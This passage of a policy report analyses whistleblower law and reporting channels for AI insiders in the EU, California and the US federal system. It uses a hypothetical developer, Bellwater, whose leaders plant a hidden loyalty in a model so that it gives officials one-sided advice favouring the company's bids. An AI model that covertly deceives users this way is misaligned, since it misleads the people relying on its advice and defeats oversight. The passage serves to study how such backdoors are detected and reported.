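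An engineer in Bellwater's Dublin office who noticed the missing inventory entry would therefore have a fairly strong case for protection. The AI Act requires providers to document their training data, and an unexplained dataset gives reasonable grounds to suspect that the documentation is incomplete. The engineer could report to an authority without first telling Bellwater. Reports to EU bodies such as the AI Office receive the same protection as reports to national authorities.

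People can also report anonymously to the AI Office. If the company later discovers who they are and retaliates, the Directive still protects them. Each member state decides whether companies and national authorities must accept anonymous reports.

The Directive permits a person to go to the press if an authority has received their report and taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They can go to the press without waiting only if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if a report to an authority would probably achieve little because someone might hide or destroy the evidence. The data engineer could perhaps use this last exception, but going to a journalist first would be risky because they would have to explain why the AI Office could not act in time.

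A report may lawfully disclose trade secrets if it meets the Directive's conditions and the person reporting reasonably believes the information is necessary to reveal a breach. That person is also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. This would usually protect an engineer who copied a log they could already open, but not one who broke into a colleague's account. The Directive does not override the protection of classified information or legal privilege.

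If the employer retaliates, the employee has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes the two are connected, and the employer must prove it had good reasons for its action. This is easier for the employee than the California test, which first requires evidence that the report contributed to the punishment.

Remedies depend on national law. In Ireland, an employee dismissed for making a protected report can receive up to five years' pay. National law may also leave gaps in protection. A directive generally doesn't bind private employers until a member state puts it into its own law, and a country whose statute lists the EU laws it covers may need to add the AI Act to the list.

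### Reports from American staff to the AI Office

Most people who could reveal a hidden loyalty in an American model work in the United States. They can use the AI Office's tool, which Pingen describes as open to people with professional ties to a provider. The Directive doesn't expressly exclude them, but they would struggle to enforce it. Under EU rules, the law of the place where someone normally works usually governs their employment, and a San Francisco engineer would have to sue a San Francisco company in a California court.

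California law might not help either. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report breaches of state or federal law, and the AI Act is neither. It is also doubtful whether the AI Office counts as a "government agency" under the section. Bellwater's data engineer could therefore give the AI Office the evidence it needs, lose their job, and have no remedy under either legal system.

The engineer could reduce this risk by also reporting the same facts to California's attorney general as a possible breach of SB 53. That report would be protected separately, although Bellwater might argue that it dismissed the engineer over the disclosure to Europe. The EU can offer anonymity but can't control how an American employer treats its staff in the United States, so the most reliable solution would be for California to amend section 1102.5 to cover reports to foreign regulators.

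### Federal contractors and fraud against the government

Federal law already protects some private-sector whistleblowers, and two of these laws suit the Bellwater case because federal agencies use its model.

Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, a federal contractor may not punish its staff for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of law related to a federal contract or the competition for one. The law also protects reports of abuse of authority relating to a contract, and of substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Staff can report to an agency's inspector general, a member of Congress, a federal official who oversees the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct.

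A model that steers officials toward Bellwater's bids fits this law better than it fits SB 53. The tester, who saw one-sided advice on a mock procurement question, would have a reasonable argument for protection. The data engineer's argument would be weaker unless something linked the missing dataset to government customers. In July 2026, the House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill to strengthen this law and widen the disclosures it protects, according to the National Whistleblower Center (2026).

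The False Claims Act protects employees, contractors and agents who try to stop fraud against the federal government. Someone who suffers retaliation can win reinstatement and double back pay. An employee would need to suspect fraud in a sale to the government, so the law would not protect staff who discover that a model misleads only private customers.

### Secrecy agreements and shares

A non-disclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal a company's confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even if they use only public facts. Companies may include either one in an employment contract or in the terms they offer a departing employee.

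In California, section 1107.1 prohibits a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from giving officials a protected report. Section 1102.5 bans company rules and policies that prevent other employees from reporting violations to the government. Neither section clearly protects an employee who describes a dangerous but lawful practice to a journalist.

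Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person, including a contractor, isn't liable under trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The data engineer could show the training log to a lawyer and ask which law Bellwater might have broken, which is probably the best first step for someone who can't name one. The immunity provision does not list foreign officials, so it may not cover a report to the AI Office.

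An agreement can silence people even if no court would enforce it. In their August 2026 article, Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that broad agreements discourage reports because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The article recommends copying Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which lets the SEC punish a company for imposing a silencing agreement even if the agreement has silenced no one. One case in the 2024 financial year led to an $18 million penalty. The rule concerns reports to the SEC about securities violations, so it would not cover most concerns about a model's behavior.

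AI companies can also use shares to put pressure on employees. Employees receive much of their pay in shares, and those at privately held companies can often sell them only when the company arranges a sale. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. SB 53 doesn't mention the loss of shares, so although a court might treat it as retaliation, an employee deciding whether to report can't count on that. Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress could settle the question with one sentence.

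### Bills in Congress

The strongest U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which senators Chuck Grassley (Republican), Chris Coons (Democrat) and four others introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry, including at companies too small to be frontier developers.

Under the bill, these people could report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system. The bill would protect reports to any member of Congress, whereas it is unclear whether Congress counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

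Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could ask for a jury trial in federal court. Companies could not use a contract to remove these rights or force a dispute into arbitration. The complaint procedure comes from aviation law, which allows only 90 days to file, so an employee who waited longer might lose the claim.

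Bellwater's data engineer would be better protected under this bill than under SB 53. A hidden loyalty in a model that advises American officials could plausibly endanger national security, and the engineer would only need to reasonably believe that the company had failed to deal with that danger. If the officials used the model only for routine tasks such as buying office software, the engineer would probably have to point to a federal crime such as wire fraud.

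Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could leave out evaluators whom developers hire to test their models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. Bellwater's engineer, for example, has a claim in California because of a breach of SB 53, but that breach would not by itself be a violation under the federal bill. Gitau and colleagues add that unpaid researchers would have no protection if a company cut off their access after an unwelcome finding.

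The Senate bill and Representative Jay Obernolte's companion bill both went to committee the day they were introduced. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) and wtfvote.us' page of the same name (2025) list no later action. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. As of early December 2026, no AI-specific federal whistleblower law was in force.

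The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 has similar remedies but covers fewer subjects. Its definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law and related rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft also refers to disclosures protected under the whistleblower law for federal employees, which include reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. That reference might protect reports of dangers that break no law, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only violations of federal AI law. A court would have to decide how a rule for government staff applies to a private company.

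In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* notes that the new bill dropped every whistleblower clause but would still displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report incidents, but would not protect employees who used it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

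The effect would vary by state. California's section 1102.5 applies to every industry and covers breaches of federal law, so it would probably survive. Bellwater's engineer could then rely on it when reporting a breach of the FRONTIER Act. But covered employees could lose their right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Staff in states without a strong general whistleblower law would have a new federal reporting channel but little protection if they used it.

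In October 2026, Representatives Schakowsky, Trahan and Kean introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). Such a law might cover reports of a model's hidden loyalty better than a law about catastrophic risk would, because selling a biased model as impartial could be deceptive even if it endangers nobody.

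Any of these bills not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

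## What happens when an insider reports

Bellwater's data engineer now has to decide where to report. The options include the EU's AI Office, California's attorney general, and the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires. The choice determines who hears about the late training run first and whether the chief executive has time to delete the log.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. The European Commission says it is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a provider of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them track their report and answer questions while staying anonymous.

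The inbox is probably the tool's most useful feature, because a first report is often too vague to act on. Officials could use it to ask the engineer for the name of the restricted dataset and the date of the run. They could also ask for a detail that only someone at Bellwater would know, to check that a competitor had not made up the report.

Anonymity is weaker when few people know the facts. If only a dozen employees saw the restricted dataset, Bellwater could check its access records to see which of them had recently opened the training log. The engineer could leave out any document that pointed to one person, but that would make the report less convincing.

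After a credible report, the AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act and may be able to examine the model under Article 92. No other recipient of such reports has such clear powers over the model. However, the office has few technical staff and can't compel the insider's colleagues to talk. The Commission's page on the whistleblower tool gives no figures for reports received or inquiries opened.

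A government official who noticed Bellwater's one-sided advice would have no professional connection to the company, so they would need to use the AI Office's separate complaint tool. According to the European Commission, that tool is not anonymous and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. The official could complain that Bellwater's assistant manipulates users, but not that Bellwater failed to assess the risks of the underlying model. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about breaches of those duties through their own channel.

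### California's attorney general

The attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline for employees in every industry. LawAI explains that the office refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. Several people might therefore handle a report about a frontier model before it reached anyone who understood it.

LawAI also criticizes, slightly too harshly, the lack of any requirement to keep reports to the attorney general anonymous or confidential. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but not afterward. The hotline also has no equivalent of the AI Office's inbox for anonymous follow-up questions.

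If the engineer reported that Bellwater had ignored its own safety framework, the attorney general could subpoena the training log and later sue. But LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a report describes a catastrophic risk but no breach of law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. It also thinks that both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services need access to specialized expertise.

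General laws fill part of this gap. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. The attorney general also called the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Bellwater sells its model as an impartial adviser, so an insider's evidence that the model isn't impartial could support a similar deception claim.

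The state has not yet published figures on insider reports under SB 53. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees the office has reviewed.

### What an internal channel is worth when leaders are suspects

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who reported each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

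If the developer is cooperative, an internal report is often the best place to start, because company engineers can look at a suspicious training run the same day, without a legal demand. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from a large provider of internal hotlines and found that companies whose employees used the hotlines more tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines later. This is a correlation, but it suggests that frequent hotline use is usually a good sign.

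Monthly updates might also have helped Bellwater's tester, who had no reason to expect an explanation when a senior engineer closed the report. If the tester had used the SB 53 channel, the company would have had to tell them what it had done in response, and a poor answer would have given them a reason to go to the attorney general.

Under SB 53, a company's duty to share reports with its officers and directors doesn't extend to anyone the employee accuses of wrongdoing. But the data engineer doesn't know who ordered the late run and so would probably accuse nobody. The quarterly report would then go to Bellwater's chief executive along with the other officers and directors. If every director were involved and the employee accused them all, the company would have no duty to tell any of them, and the law doesn't designate anyone outside the company to receive the report instead.

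The law also lets the company decide who runs the channel. LawAI warns that the company might choose an executive who could be the subject of a report, or in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company. The law doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify who reported, and doing so is easier if only a small safety team can use the channel.

If the engineer suspects the leadership, an internal report is therefore more likely to warn the four people behind the loyalty than to stop them. It could still reach the honest members of Bellwater's board, and it would leave a dated record that would be risky for the company to delete. California doesn't require employees to report internally first, so the engineer could go to the attorney general, give officials time to secure the log, and use the internal channel afterwards.

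### Early disputes at OpenAI

Most public disputes between AI companies and their insiders have involved OpenAI. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. The company then told former employees it would not enforce the agreements.

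The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn" about AI, which VentureBeat printed in full. The signatories asked companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism of risks, and called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. SB 53 later required an anonymous internal channel but did not require an independent organization to receive reports.

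Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. The complaint was fair, although the signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. OpenAI responded that it had an anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was needed.

Another dispute that year concerned Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in April. He said that he had alarmed managers by sending board members a memo about weak security, and that the company's stated reason for firing him was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. OpenAI later said his concerns did not lead to his departure. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* found the account troubling if true and complete, but cautioned that it was only one side.

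In 2025, former OpenAI employees instead wrote openly to California's attorney general. Goldman reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that they called the company's plan to become a for-profit business a "palpable threat" to its nonprofit mission. In May, OpenAI said its nonprofit would keep control, and in October it accepted conditions from the attorney general. The attorney general's office was already examining the plan, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. The former employees had the advantage that the plan was already public and the attorney general had clear authority over charities.

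OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to TechSpot, a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. Landymore quotes her calling the allegation "absolutely false" and OpenAI saying that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The public facts don't settle who is right. Her disagreement with the company was also about a product that Altman himself had announced, so the case is weak evidence about whether someone would expose a secret.

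### The October 2026 dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

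A week later, the three gave their own accounts, which Forlini (2026) compared with the company's in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She had received access to the account for recruiting, and IT staff had not removed her access when she asked. According to the October commentary by Koch and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers, Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

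In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and said that the abrupt dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons.

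Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing model designs to an outside expert over Signal. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, which had investigated the break-in alongside METR. OpenAI had some reason to be nervous about leaks, because one of its engineers had been arrested before the dismissals, accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to disappear. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

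OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge for themselves. If the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to show what, if anything, the researchers revealed. California's whistleblower laws probably wouldn't cover a private chat with an outside researcher, even if the chat was about a real danger. An employee at another company could reasonably conclude that writing to the attorney general is safer than talking informally with an expert.

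On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that, according to their letter, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the letter, which cites The New York Times. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

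If that account is right, two employees identified a serious weakness and told the people who could fix it, but the company didn't act in time. On the day of the House letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident through its new monitoring, which would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. The employees' report could have been much more useful to an official with the power to ask for the monitoring records.

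A general public warning can have more political effect than a specific private one. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic and posted a resignation letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. The letter united three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Coxon was concerned that AI could escape human control, as BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported. Many people already shared that fear, so a warning could spread without proof about any one model, whereas an accusation that Bellwater's model secretly favors its makers would need evidence.

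### Whether anyone would speak

Suppose each person who knows about a hidden loyalty has a 5% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is about 23% for five people and 92% for fifty. On these figures, a large conspiracy would be hard to keep secret. The 5% and the other inputs in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real reporting rate at AI companies.

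| Illustrative assumption | Five insiders | Fifty insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 5% chance of reporting | 23% | 92% |
| Each has a 9.5% chance at half of companies and 0.5% at the other half | 21% | 61% |
| Each has a 1% chance, because the leaders chose loyal people | 5% | 39% |
| Each has a 10% chance of understanding what they saw, then a 5% chance of reporting | 2.5% | 22% |

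In the second row, the average is still 5%, but people at the same company influence one another. If managers have just dismissed a colleague who spoke up, everyone becomes more cautious at once, so adding more insiders helps much less. The third row is closer to Bellwater, where the chief executive would hardly have chosen collaborators at random, and those collaborators would also expose themselves to punishment by reporting.

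The last row concerns people outside the plan, such as the data engineer and the tester. They have less to lose if the truth comes out, but each saw only a fragment with an innocent explanation. Leaders who want to keep a secret can divide the work so that most people see only fragments. If AI agents take over more of the data preparation and training, fewer people may see anything at all.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how long a fairly large group can stay silent about a machine that behaves differently under test. From 2008, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year before an employee, against instructions, told California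 officials about the software in August 2015. About 50 employees came forward with information that autumn, after Volkswagen offered an amnesty. Several might have talked earlier if someone had asked them and offered protection.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees brought 17% of them to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. The study covers only discovered frauds, so it can't show how often everyone kept quiet.

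### Paid rewards

Money seems to make employees more willing to report. In health care, people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care differs from other industries in other ways too.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known American whistleblower program. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer files for them. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC awarded $255 million to 47 people, an average of about $5.4 million. An award of that size would exceed the nearly $2 million in shares that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI, but someone considering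 a report can't count on receiving one.

Rewards also attract weak tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips that year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An AI regulator with a few dozen technical staff would need a quick way to set weak tips aside.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Whistleblower Directive offers a reward. Copying the SEC's formula into SB 53 would achieve little, because the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. That penalty would not exceed the SEC's threshold for paying a reward, and if it did, a 30% share would be $300,000. The formula would suit the AI Act better. If the Commission fined a company €300 million, the maximum for a turnover of €10 billion, a reward of 10–30% would be €30–90 million.

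Bellwater's employees might already qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act, because federal agencies pay for the model. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15–30% of the money recovered. The court keeps the complaint secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates, so Bellwater's leaders would not learn of it immediately. The engineer with screenshots on a personal phone could sue too, but a court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and anyone convicted for their part in it receives nothing.

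### What a tip is worth

A tip should raise an official's estimate of the chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, but it isn't proof. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1% of frontier models have a hidden loyalty, that someone sends a tip in 30% of those cases, and that someone mistakenly or maliciously sends one in 2% of the others. Among 10,000 models, 100 would have a hidden loyalty, and 30 of those would be reported. There would also be 198 false tips about the other 9,900. A tip would therefore be right in 30 of 228 cases, or about 13%.

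That probability is far too low to justify a public accusation or a fine, but easily high enough to justify a document demand, which takes some staff time if the company is innocent. Neither Article 91 nor a California investigative subpoena requires officials to think a violation is likely. Silence is much weaker evidence than a tip. With the same inputs, it lowers the probability only from 1% to about 0.7%.

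How much a tip raises the probability of wrongdoing depends heavily on the rate of false tips. If false tips occurred in 10% of innocent cases, a tip would raise the probability to only about 3%. If they occurred in 0.5%, it would raise it to about 38%. Officials can better distinguish real tips from false ones by asking follow-up questions, since a real insider can usually supply details that a crank can't.

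A second tip could matter even more. If the data engineer and the tester each reported independently, the probability would rise to about 69%. If they had compared notes first, the second report would add less. Officials should therefore ask each of them what they saw themselves and what they heard from someone else.

A tip also shows officials where to look. The data engineer can name a run and a dataset. But if officials asked Bellwater for that one dataset, its leaders would realize that someone had talked, and probably who. The AI Office could protect the engineer by sending several providers the same routine request for a list of their training runs, which would still oblige Bellwater to account for the late run.
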